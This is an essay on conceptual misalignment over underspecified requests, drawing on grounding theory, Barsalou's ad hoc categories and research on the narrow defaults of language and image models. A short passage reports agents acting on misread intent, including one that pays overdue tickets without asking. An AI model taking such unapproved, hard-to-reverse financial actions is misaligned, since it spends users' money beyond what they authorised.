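# Conceptual misalignment between people and AI systems over underspecified requests

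## What a request leaves open

Conceptual misalignment occurs when two parties understand a concept differently in a way that matters for something they are doing together. Colleagues run into it constantly and usually resolve it by talking. People now run into it with AI systems too, because they make requests in ordinary language, which rarely specifies every detail of the result. For example, someone asks for a "clearer" paragraph or a "more engaging" design and gets one that fits those words but isn't what they had in mind.

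*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) describes a science camp poster with muted colours, dense text and a formal typeface. A client asks for a version that is "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". One reader, human or machine, chooses bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoon characters, but the client had pictured far less text, a few bold shapes and a design that makes a child curious. On seeing the cartoons, she might explain that she wanted something simpler that a child could take in from across the room. Neither side has misunderstood the English, and the request allows both designs because either could reasonably count as more appealing to a five-year-old.

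*Alignment Games*, a framework from September 2026, names this kind of difference and describes the exchanges through which a person and an AI system could find and correct it. Its three authors based the proposal on cognitive science and worked examples, and did not test it on users.

### Underspecified, ambiguous, vague

A request is underspecified when it and its context leave open a choice that matters to the person who made it. Ambiguity and vagueness can also leave a hearer in doubt, but for different reasons. An ambiguous expression has several distinct senses, such as "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A vague expression may have only one sense, but that sense has no sharp boundary. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is "tall".

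The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates underspecification with an order for filet mignon. The phrase has one meaning and does not mention cooking, yet a diner who gets raw meat will complain that this is not what she meant. A customer who says the same words at a butcher's counter gets raw meat and does not complain. Whether a request is underspecified therefore depends on both the words and the setting. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) likewise defines a query to an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools such as email or payments, as underspecified when the query and the available context do not single out the actions the user intended. By this definition, the same query can become well specified in a richer context. If the client had already sent over some museum posters she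 admired, her one line about the five-year-old would have left much less open.

"Appealing" is vague as well, since no clear line separates appealing posters from the rest. But a clearer line would not have helped the client, because she and the designer differ over which qualities make a poster appealing. Real requests often combine these problems, and theorists disagree about how to distinguish them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity.

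AI researchers use the terms even less uniformly, which matters when comparing their results. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reserves "underspecified" for requests that state the problem clearly but omit facts needed to solve it, as when a patient leaves out a relevant symptom. *LHAW* (2026) applies the word to tasks that an agent cannot complete without the missing information. Under either definition, the poster example would count as ambiguous. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, instead count ambiguous words as one type of underspecification. The poster example fits another of their types, the undetermined standard, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches.

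Huang and colleagues also estimated how common underspecified questions are. They used a language model to classify questions from four widely used question-answering benchmarks, and it labelled 15.9% of those in TriviaQA and 53.4% of those in FRAMES as underspecified. The figures are rough because the classifier matched existing labels only 71% to 77% of the time. The researchers then had models rewrite the underspecified questions in complete form, and GPT-4o's score on one benchmark rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. Huang and colleagues treat this gain as an upper bound because the rewriting models had seen the correct answers. Still, it suggests that a good part of what looked like missing knowledge was due to the questions. These were all factual questions with a fixed answer, and a request to make something probably leaves more open.

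### Gaps that matter and gaps that don't

Every request leaves gaps, and most of them are harmless. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, separate gaps where the speaker has a preference, perhaps an unspoken one, from gaps where the speaker would accept anything, as in "use any reasonable color scheme". A hearer can guess wrongly only where the speaker has a preference. Some speakers deliberately leave the choice to the hearer, as when a manager tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" and trusts the engineer's judgement, though some choices would still be unacceptable. Others discover what they prefer only after seeing a result.

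The distinction is easy to write down. Let *M* be the set of all possible outputs, for instance all possible posters. Let *C*<sub>exp</sub> be the conditions that the request states, and *C*<sub>imp</sub> the conditions that the person intends and does not state. Each condition *c* gives 1 for an output that meets it and 0 for an output that fails it. The acceptable outputs for a task *T* are then

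⟦*T*⟧ = { *y* ∈ *M* : *c*(*y*) = 1 for every *c* in *C*<sub>exp</sub> ∪ *C*<sub>imp</sub> }

The cartoon poster meets every condition in *C*<sub>exp</sub> but fails at least one in *C*<sub>imp</sub>, namely that there should be little text. The designer can read *C*<sub>exp</sub> in the request but has to guess *C*<sub>imp</sub>. This notation simplifies real intentions by making every condition pass-or-fail. A client who wants a poster to be both playful and readable may well accept less of one to get more of the other.

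### Why speakers leave things out

Speakers could in principle state everything in *C*<sub>imp</sub>, but they don't, for good reasons. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more. He compared this to mending a car together, where someone who needs four screws expects to be handed four, rather than two or six. A client who lists the margin widths for a designer with twenty years' experience is giving more information than he needs. If she doesn't mention margins, he assumes the usual ones will do.

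Spelling out a request also takes effort, which Wagner and colleagues quantify. They measure how demanding a task is by its specificity, σ, which is roughly the number of bits of information an acceptable output must carry about the one the person envisaged. If all posters are equally likely and one in 1,024 would be acceptable, σ is ten bits. A request for "a poem" has low specificity, while reproducing a particular image has the highest possible. They prove that a description in everyday language needs, on average, at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ is the overhead of using a general-purpose language for a special subject. For example, most bananas in pictures are yellow, yet people seldom say "yellow banana", so everyday language is an inefficient code for images. A short request is therefore efficient when many results would be acceptable, or when the speaker can rely on the hearer to fill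 in the rest.

A speaker can count on the hearer because they share common ground. The psychologist Herbert Clark defines this, in *Common Ground* (2025), as everything that the members of a group take themselves to know, believe, perceive or assume in common. Two people who believe the same thing can safely leave it unsaid only if each also takes it that both of them believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* points out that even with a sentence as short as "She did it", the hearer needs common ground to know who "she" is and what "it" was.

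Clark distinguishes personal common ground, which people build through shared experiences, from communal common ground, which they can presume because they belong to the same community, such as dentists or French Canadians. A client who says "like the one we did last spring" relies on personal common ground, while one who asks for "professional styling" relies on conventions that she expects any designer to know. When a speaker overestimates either kind, the hearer fills the gap with different background assumptions, usually without noticing it. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, describes one explanation from relevance theory, which is that a listener accepts the first accessible interpretation that seems relevant enough.

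### Checking that one has been understood

People catch many of these errors because they check as they go. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this checking "grounding". Through it, people jointly establish that they have understood each other and so add what was said to their common ground. In a conversation they analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan hold that he succeeded in asking his question only once they could both assume she had understood it, whereas the usual view is that he asked it as soon as he uttered it.

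People can never understand each other perfectly, so they settle for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They look for positive evidence of understanding rather than relying on the absence of complaints. This evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh" or unbroken attention. A fitting reply is especially good evidence, because an answer shows how the hearer understood the question.

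Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the work they do together, from the start of an utterance until both accept it. Saying something rough and letting the partner help often takes less joint effort than composing a flawless sentence alone. A one-line request to a human designer opens an exchange, and the client can expect a question or a sketch before the designer spends a week on cartoons. Abbaschian cites research in which people in conversation began such a correction, or repair, about once every 1.4 minutes.

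AI systems fit awkwardly into this practice. Most systems that take such requests are built around a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. With this training alone, the model might continue a request with another request. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses, so that the model carries out requests. For a poster, it might write layout code or a description for an image generator. It works from the words of the request, any context the user or the software supplies, and patterns learned in training, without access to the picture in the client's head.

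Clark doubts that people can build much common ground with such a system. A chatbot has no biography and belongs to no profession or town, and the only community it shares with an English-speaking user is that of English speakers. A nuclear physicist may not know whether she can talk to it about quarks as she would to a colleague.​​ 

Clark's doubt applies more to what users can safely presume than to what models contain, since the models' training text covers a good deal of physics. Some assistants now also keep a memory of earlier sessions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) studies whether the results of grounding survive when software compresses a conversation into such a memory. It cites a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that language models perform fewer grounding acts than people do and tend to presume common ground instead of building it. Models have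 changed a lot since 2024, so the size of that gap today is uncertain. When a system doesn't check its understanding, the client first sees how it took her request in the finished poster.

### Agreement on the words, disagreement on the concept

Even careful checking can miss the problem. Suppose the designer asks the client whether she means this poster, whether it is for five-year-olds, and whether she wants it to look more appealing. She says yes each time, and he draws the cartoons. They have the same poster, audience and words in mind, but they still differ on what "appealing" requires. Abbaschian similarly points out that the mathematical theory of communication deals with the accurate transmission of signals, but two people can receive the same signal with complete accuracy and give it different meanings.

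Subramonyam and colleagues define conceptual misalignment as a difference between the interpretations that guide the person's and the AI system's work, whether or not the two use the same words. These interpretations can differ in which qualities count, what form each should take, what the result must not violate, and which aim comes first when two conflict. The definition does not require a model to have concepts as people do. An AI system's "interpretation" is a working description of how it is treating the task, and the framework does not assume that this description accurately reflects the model's internal state.

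Clark and Brennan could fairly reply that this is ordinary grounding left unfinished, since the designer does not yet understand what the client meant. Subramonyam and colleagues nearly concede this when they say that the common ground is incomplete in how the two parties conceive of "visually appealing". The separate name "conceptual misalignment" is still useful because people can agree on the words and what they refer to without noticing that their concepts differ, and once they agree, they have little reason to keep checking.

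### Other ways a result can go wrong

In AI safety, "misalignment" more often refers to what a system is trying to do, particularly when it pursues aims its operators do not want. But an assistant can try to do what someone wants and still misunderstand the instruction. She et al. make the same distinction for agents, separating malicious behaviour from actions based on a misunderstanding or an unjustified assumption about the user's intent.

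Lack of ability and disobedience also differ from conceptual misalignment. A model may understand that the client wants large, legible lettering but be unable to produce it, or she may have written "no cartoons" and got cartoons anyway. One test is to ask what another sentence from her would change. If the only problem is conceptual misalignment, adding "less text, bolder shapes" should fix much of it. The addition would not supply a missing skill, and a model that ignores explicit instructions may ignore this one too. It also would not change the aims of a system that had understood her but was working towards something else.

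In one example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "request $30 from Daniel", and the agent sends Daniel $30 instead. The instruction was clear, but the agent chose the wrong action. In another example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets without asking, although the user might have wanted it to reject the request or just report it. This second failure is the same kind as the poster problem, but a payment is harder to reverse than a drawing.

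People often cannot tell from a single result which kind of failure produced it. A model may produce a crowded poster because its concept of what five-year-olds like includes crowded posters, or because it failed to carry out a simple design.

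## How people build a meaning for the task at hand

Before the request arrived, the designer probably had no settled view of what makes a science camp poster appealing to a five-year-old, and the client may not have had one either, so each had to work one out. Psychologists have long argued about how people do this, and *Alignment Games* mainly follows one of them, Lawrence Barsalou.

Barsalou argues in *Situated Conceptualization* (2016) that people store a concept such as "chair" as a large network of knowledge and activate only part of it on any one occasion. This differs from the traditional view, in which a person keeps the concept in long-term memory as a fixed unit and retrieves all of it whenever the word comes up. Every encounter with a chair leaves a trace, and over the years these traces build up into knowledge about how chairs look, where they stand and what people do in them.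 Which part of this knowledge becomes active depends on what the person has met often and on what matters now. Someone who thinks of a chair on a jet expects certain controls and a certain feeling of sitting in it, and would expect other things of a chair on a ski lift.

People build a meaning on the spot from the situation, their goals and their past experience. Barsalou calls this meaning a situated conceptualisation. It covers the whole scene, including the setting, the other people and the likely actions. It also leaves a memory trace that the person draws on to interpret later situations.

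### Categories made for a purpose

A shirt, a toothbrush and a novel have little in common, but someone planning a trip may group them as things to pack in a suitcase. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) called such groupings ad hoc categories and compared them with common categories such as fruit and birds. Members of a common category share features that tend to occur together. Animals with feathers, for example, usually fly and build nests. Ad hoc categories cut across these clusters of features, and most people rarely think of them. People create them to serve a goal, such as getting the right things out of a burning house.

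Barsalou tested whether people already have ad hoc categories in memory. In one experiment, 36 undergraduates each tried to memorise 48 words in 12 groups of four. Some saw common categories with labels, some saw ad hoc categories with labels such as "can fall on your head", and the rest saw random groupings with no label. Students with common categories later recalled at least one word from 9.4 of the 12 groups on average. Students with ad hoc categories managed 7.3, the same as those with random groupings. The ad hoc labels did help students recall more words from each group they remembered at all, compared with students who saw random groupings.

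In another experiment, knowing a goal helped people agree on what a set of items had in common. Barsalou gave 24 students sets of four items and asked what category each set belonged to. One set was getting involved in local politics, getting rich, having a garage sale and going to school. Half the students first read a short story, which for this set was about Martin, who had moved to California and couldn't make friends. For ad hoc sets like this one, the twelve students without stories named nearly six different categories per set on average, while the twelve with stories named just over two. The stories didn't affect how easily students found the category for sets of fruit, birds or sports.

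Goals also affect which members count as good examples. In a common category, the items that most resemble the other members are usually the better examples, which is why a chair is more typical furniture than a bookcase. Members of ad hoc categories are too unlike one another for resemblance to explain which ones are typical. Yet when Barsalou had students rate how typical various examples were, they agreed about as much as they did for common categories. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.56 for ad hoc categories and 0.50 for common ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

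He explains this by saying that people compare each item with an ideal tied to the goal. For "things not to eat on a diet", the more calories a food has, the better an example it is. He proposes that people give every feature unrelated to the goal a weight of zero. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) describes a later study, from 1985, in which Barsalou compared several possible predictors of these judgements. Resemblance to other members was the best predictor for categories of objects. For goal-based categories, closeness to an ideal and how often people had met the item as a member of the category were both much better predictors. The ideal can be something that hardly exists, such as a food with zero calories.

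If this is right, the client and the designer could rank the same two drafts in opposite orders without either judging badly. Suppose her ideal is a poster that a child can take in at a glance, and his is one full of things a child would enjoy. Each extra cartoon character then makes a draft worse by her standard and better by his.

### The designer's reading, step by step

Subramonyam and colleagues draw on this literature to describe how a person interprets a request through perception, retrieval, reasoning and simulation. These four processes take place in working memory, which holds the information the person is currently using, and they repeat until the interpretation is stable enough to act on.

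Because the designer has a young child in mind, he notices the poster's muted colours, dense text and formal typeface and sees them as faults. If the client had asked for a "clearer" poster, he might have noticed the typeface and layout and left the colours alone. His goal affects what he notices as well as how he judges it. *Flexible Conceptual Representations* (Truman and Kutas, 2024) reviews experiments that support this. In one, people responded faster to "cucumber" after seeing "emerald", which names another green thing, but only if they had done a colour-naming task beforehand.

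What he notices then reminds him of things he knows. The typeface may remind him of the lettering in children's books, and the science camp may suggest experiments and play. He may also think of toy packaging or last month's job, since people more easily recall what they have used recently or often. Two people can easily think of different things at this stage. Barsalou asked 20 students for the first four examples of a category that came to mind. Their 80 answers contained about 20 different examples for a common category and 37 for an ad hoc one. Yet when he supplied the examples, students agreed equally well about both kinds of category. So the designer might never think of a children's museum display but immediately see why it was relevant if the client mentioned it.

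Barsalou suggests that when people have no ready list of examples in memory, they generate candidates and test them. Someone who wants a restaurant for watching the sunset might go through the local restaurants they know and check each for large west-facing windows.

Next, the designer has to organise this material. He decides that colour, lettering and imagery matter, that the colours should be bright and the letters rounded, and that the science must stay accurate. He might borrow the lively layout of a birthday invitation and replace the balloons with science pictures. Barsalou describes a simpler way to make a new concept, which is to add or remove a property of a familiar one. A person furnishing an office turns "desk" into "desk with a large surface", and a dieter orders a salad without dressing.

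Finally, the designer can imagine the poster in use. If he pictures a child standing in front of it, the cartoons may seem fine. If he pictures the child across a hallway, he has to think about whether the lettering is legible, and if he pictures the poster outdoors, about contrast. Truman and Kutas describe an experiment in which imagination affected what people could quickly bring to mind. People who imagined driving a car were faster to confirm that it has interior parts, such as a steering wheel, than people who imagined washing one. Barsalou uses "simulation" more broadly. In his account, whenever people use a concept, their brains partly re-create the experience of the thing, mostly without their noticing.

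Once the designer draws something, he has a new poster to look at, and the cycle repeats. If he had pictured the hallway early on, he might have arrived at the client's few bold shapes on his own. Subramonyam and colleagues offer this untested account as a working model for repairing misunderstandings, not a complete theory of thinking.

### What each person brings

Two people who think in much the same way can still interpret a task differently because they start from different material, some of which comes from the situation. The client may have walked down the hallway where the poster will hang, while the designer has only a file on his screen. People who have to imagine a situation rely more on inference, and they tend to think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or place. Scale also matters, since a poster for one office event raises fewer questions than a campaign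 that will run for months in many places.

People also bring different goals. A designer who cares most about clarity will understand "appealing" differently from one who cares most about novelty, and a brand rule or a short deadline may exclude some designs before the designer considers them. Subramonyam and colleagues add that people form more abstract ideas when they think about why they are doing something than when they think about how to do it. For example, a client who wants children to become curious about science is thinking more abstractly than a designer choosing a font.

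Expertise changes people's concepts in ways they can forget. Taxonomists, landscapers and park workers sort trees differently because they do different things with them. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, give the example of "hazard". Toxicologists apply the word to anything that could cause harm, including water, since a person can drink too much of it. Most other people use it for something likely to hurt them. Deep expertise can also make a person slower to reconsider a concept.

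Barsalou (2023), in *Implications of Grounded Cognition for Conceptual Processing Across Cultures*, argues that if people learn concepts from the situations they live through, and those situations differ between cultures, their concepts should differ greatly too. His example is going out for "a wee dram" in Scotland, which involves a pub, whisky, drizzle, rugby on the television and perhaps an argument about independence. He has never done cross-cultural research and relies on other people's evidence. Subramonyam and colleagues give a smaller example, the word "drink", which people will take to mean something non-alcoholic if the drink follows Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer.

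### How much concepts vary

In 1987 Barsalou reviewed his own, largely unpublished, measurements of how much people agree when they rate how typical various examples are. Scott, who disagrees with him about what the measurements mean, reports that the average correlation between two people's ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 across 20 groups. Eleanor Rosch, whose experiments made typicality a central topic in psychology in the 1970s, had found much higher agreement, but she had compared the average ratings of two halves of a group. Averages become steadier as groups grow, so they can match closely even when individuals disagree a good deal.

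Barsalou also had people repeat their ratings. In 1984, another psychologist, Bellezza, ran similar comparisons by asking people to list examples of categories or properties of things twice, a week apart. The tasks use different measures, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Task | Same person on two occasions | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how typical examples are (Barsalou) | about 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
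| Listing examples of a category (Bellezza) | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Listing properties of a thing (Bellezza) | about 0.50 | about 0.20 |

People were more consistent with themselves than with one another on every task, but never fully consistent. Truman and Kutas also cite Barsalou's 1993 finding that when people defined the same words, such as "bird", two weeks apart, their definitions overlapped by only about 66%. Someone who leaves "lays eggs" out of the second definition still knows that birds lay eggs. Truman and Kutas suggest that people call up only part of what they know each time, which would also explain why listing things from memory is less consistent than rating them.

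In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimated how many versions of a concept exist in a population. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States. Half made judgements about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and chose which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. Everyone saw 36 such pairs twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

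The researchers then sorted people into groups with similar answers. Their statistical method favors few groups and adds more only when the answers justify it. It also allows for random inconsistency, which they set to match the 88%. With about 100 people per concept, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% across the animals and from 13% to 33% across the politicians.

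A sample of 100 people will miss rare versions, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If many species turn up only once in a survey, there are probably more to find. Let *S*<sub>obs</sub> be the number of groups in the sample, *n* the number of people, *f*<sub>1</sub> the number of groups with one person in them and *f*<sub>2</sub> the number with two. The basic estimate of the total is

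*S* = *S*<sub>obs</sub> + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · *f*<sub>1</sub>² / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose 100 people fall into ten groups, of which four contain one person and two contain two. The formula adds about four unseen groups, for a total of 14. Marti and colleagues used a version with a further correction. Their estimates across all the words ran from about 5 to 50, and they concluded that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns. The range is wide partly because the estimate depends heavily on the few people who fit no larger group.

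A second experiment used features instead of similarity. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features of animals or politicians, such as whether a finch is smart. The answers formed 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians, close to the first result. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were split on whether seals are graceful.

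These variants are fairly fine distinctions. Two people with the same knowledge of finches could land in different groups because one compared animals by size and the other by where they live, and Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgements depend on the basis of comparison. The 88% also comes from questions repeated within the same experiment, so it does not show that people would stay in the same group a month later. But the study could easily have missed some differences, because it used a short list of questions and its participants were fairly similar. The meaning of a phrase like "visually appealing" may well vary more than that of "finch", since people generally differ more over abstract concepts than concrete ones.

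### People expect others to agree

The participants in the 2023 study also guessed, for every pair, how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer. They typically guessed about two-thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%, so even people whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority. Their guesses rose only for questions on which nearly everyone agreed.

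In the 2019 study, Martí and colleagues found the same overconfidence among 104 people who classified borderline cases, such as whether dusk is day or night, and whether taking wealth from the rich and giving it to the poor is equality or inequality. They estimated about five versions of each word, fewer than in the later study, although they had picked cases likely to divide people. The number of versions evidently depends a good deal on the questions and the sample. The overestimate of agreement appeared in both studies and is the firmer finding.

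It may also be one reason people overestimate their common ground with a hearer and leave out things that matter. But people in both studies answered alone, and a conversation would have given them chances to notice the difference.

### Whether concepts have a stable core

Much of this variation would also arise if each person had a stable concept that differed from other people's. Scott defends the traditional view this way, pointing out that disagreement between people is ordinary in psychology and does not show that any one person's concept changes. The results of Marti and colleagues fit this view well, because their participants answered consistently and fell into groups. Marti and colleagues also say that their findings do not support the idea that every use of a concept is unique.

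Barsalou therefore needs evidence that concepts change within a person, and Scott thinks that evidence is weak. Most of the inconsistency in repeated ratings came from middling examples. A person can waver between 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale without any change in the underlying concept, and people were indeed more consistent when they ranked examples than when they rated them.

The two sides also disagree about context. In a 1983 experiment by Roth and Shoben, people who had read about secretaries gossiping over a beverage during their morning break rated coffee and tea as much more typical beverages than they otherwise would. Barsalou found that American students chose robins and sparrows as typical birds from an American point of view, but swans and peacocks from an imagined Chinese one. He takes such shifts as evidence that concepts change with context. Scott replies that these people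 were probably rating a different concept, such as "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", and that their concept of a beverage may have stayed the same.

Scott also tested whether people build a concept from the list of examples in front of them, as they could in most typicality studies, which show all the examples of a category on one page. He had 31 students rate examples one at a time on a screen, in random order and mixed with examples from nine other categories. He compared their ratings with those of 32 students who had used printed lists and with Rosch's published averages. If people were building the concept from the list, the ratings should have differed. Scott concludes that the results support stable concepts.

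Truman and Kutas put more weight on studies of how quickly context has an effect. After reading about an eagle in the sky, people were faster to recognise a drawing of an eagle with its wings spread than one of an eagle sitting. In the studies they review, such effects can appear within a few hundred milliseconds of a word. That leaves little time to fetch a fixed concept and then adjust it, though it doesn't rule this out. Instead of asking whether a core exists, Truman and Kutas prefer to ask how likely each feature is to become active, and how strongly. They propose that this depends on how prominent the feature already was for the person and on the current context. A feature that came to mind nearly every time would look much like a core, but others would vary with the sentence. For example, "cherries" would bring redness to mind in a sentence about someone's lips and roundness in a sentence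 about cherries rolling across the floor.

This dispute matters less for the poster, because Scott's argument is about everyday words such as "bird" and "furniture". He accepts Barsalou's view that people may well construct ad hoc concepts as they need them, and "more visually appealing for a five-year-old" looks much more like an ad hoc concept than an everyday word.

Ad hoc concepts can become stable with use, though. Barsalou describes unpublished work with Brian Ross in which people saw a list and then estimated how many members of a category were on it. They did this well for common categories but at first could not do it for ad hoc ones. After using the ad hoc categories repeatedly for a week, they did equally well with both. Similarly, a designer who makes children's posters every week may already have an idea of what appeals to children, while a client commissioning her first one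 has to build hers from scratch.

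## How a language model settles what the request leaves open

When the client's request comes in, the language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare this to rolling a die on which more likely words have more sides. The model does not search its training text during this process, though that text contains more about children's posters than any designer could read in a lifetime.

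Suppose the model is writing a description of the new poster to give to an image generator, and has written "a bright, cheerful poster with". "Cartoon animals" is a likely continuation and "three black shapes" an unlikely one. Once "cartoon" is in the text, rounded letters and smiling planets become likelier too. The model doesn't need a separate step to decide what the client means by "appealing". Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, which can bring up alternatives, but they produce that reasoning the same way.

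Everything in the context affects how likely each output is. If the client attaches museum posters she admires, a sparse design becomes more likely. Where the context doesn't affect a choice, the outcome depends on what training made likely. Models tend to answer without asking, so the client usually gets that default.

### Why the typical choice wins

*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes how several stages of a language model's development favour common choices. A model that learns to predict text gives common phrases and ideas more probability than rare ones. Later training narrows the range, and so do the usual sampling settings, which filter out the least likely continuations. Newer models also learn partly from the output of older ones, which can make rare ideas even rarer.

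Much of that later training is preference optimisation. Raters compare responses, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour responses the model was already likely to produce before this stage, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Even a developer who measures the raters' preferences perfectly will therefore reproduce their bias towards conventional responses, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

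A short calculation shows how this can work. In a standard form of preference optimisation, the developer rewards responses that raters like and penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Let *p*<sub>old</sub>(*y*) be the earlier probability of a response *y*, *r*(*y*) its reward and *β* the strength of the penalty. The best new probabilities are then

*p*<sub>new</sub>(*y*) ∝ *p*<sub>old</sub>(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

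Suppose raters think three kinds of poster equally good but unknowingly add a bonus for familiarity, *α* · ln *p*<sub>old</sub>(*y*). The formula becomes

*p*<sub>new</sub>(*y*) ∝ *p*<sub>old</sub>(*y*)<sup>1 + *α*/*β*</sup>

If *α* equals *β*, the exponent is 2. A model that used to produce cartoons 60% of the time, photographs 30% and designs made of a few bold shapes 10% would now produce them about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. The bold shapes would nearly disappear, although no rater thought they were a worse design.

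*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traces the loss of variety to preference optimisation, whereas training on example answers preserved it. After preference optimisation, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, repeated answers all had much the same meaning. The contrast between the two stages is informative, even though factual questions are an odd test of variety, since a good model should give the same answer each time.

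Language models now do some of the rating, and they seem to have a similar preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges prefer text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. Still, training doesn't have to narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' output varies more than the human text it should match, and that training on examples can correct both too much and too little variety.

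### How uniform the defaults are in text

The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They turned each response into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then used these lists to score how similar the responses were, with 1 being a perfect match. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the model's responses was above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

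Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Using the original responses, they found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

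Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the earlier study's most striking example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and many others appeared a few times each. Time was also one of the topics with the least varied responses, out of the twelve they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers nobody can tell whether the models are narrower than people or just similar to them. The researchers started collecting metaphors from people online but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

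Moon and colleagues also compared models with people on other tasks. In one, 240 people and 66 models each listed ten uses for a brick. The people's lists went much further from familiar clusters of ideas, such as building things or weighing things down. The human lists that went furthest beyond the models' were rated more original, and across nine measures in three kinds of task, unusual human answers were never clearly worse. This suggests that people's wider range isn't just a matter of having more bad ideas. College admissions essays least like a model's were rated more creative, and the students who wrote them went on to get slightly higher grades. So a default can leave out good options, perhaps including the client's few bold shapes.

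Rewording a request does make responses more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, one of which told the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea's share of the responses they could classify fell from 48% to about 34% under the strongest rewordings, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A client who asks for something "unexpected" may therefore get something other than the cartoons, but the word doesn't specify the design she has in mind.

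### How image generators fill the gaps

An image generator has to choose details that a written request can leave out, such as the colour of a cake. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses the term "attribute hallucination" for any detail that the generator adds without being asked, such as making a wedding cake white and tiered or a child smiling and outdoors. The term seems too harsh, because every picture needs some details that the request didn't specify. These become a problem when the generator keeps adding the same ones and the user wanted others.

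Some of these choices happen before drawing begins. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) reports that three commercial generators rewrite the user's prompt internally, and only one, Ideogram v3, returns the rewritten text. GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana could change "appealing" to "colourful cartoon style" without the user seeing it.

The image model then has to fill in what its prompt leaves open. Many image models start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to read the internal state of one such model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, partway through this process and answer questions about the finished picture. For the prompt "capital letter a", a question might be what colour the letter will be. By the sixth of 28 steps, the language model could already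 read the layout, lighting and viewpoint fairly well. Colours, textures and clothing became much easier to read later. The image model may settle those details later, or they may be harder to detect early on. If posters follow the same order, the crowded layout that the client dislikes is among the first things to take shape.

Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, separated what a generator draws by default from what it can draw on request. They wrote 930 prompts without visual details, such as "A table in a living room", and 14,641 versions that added one, such as a metal table. Another model then scored how clearly each attribute appeared in the images. For a prompt *p* and an attribute *a*, the measure is

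*S*(*p*, *a*) = (average score for *a*) − (average score for the other attributes of its type)

If a prompt for a table names no material and every material scores near zero, the generator has no default material. The larger models in the study had stronger defaults than the smaller ones, but they were better at producing an attribute on request. One older model drew refrigerators in only a few colours unless the prompt named another. Such a default is easy to change once the user knows what to ask for. There were exceptions, including requests for a "closed refrigerator", which caused trouble.

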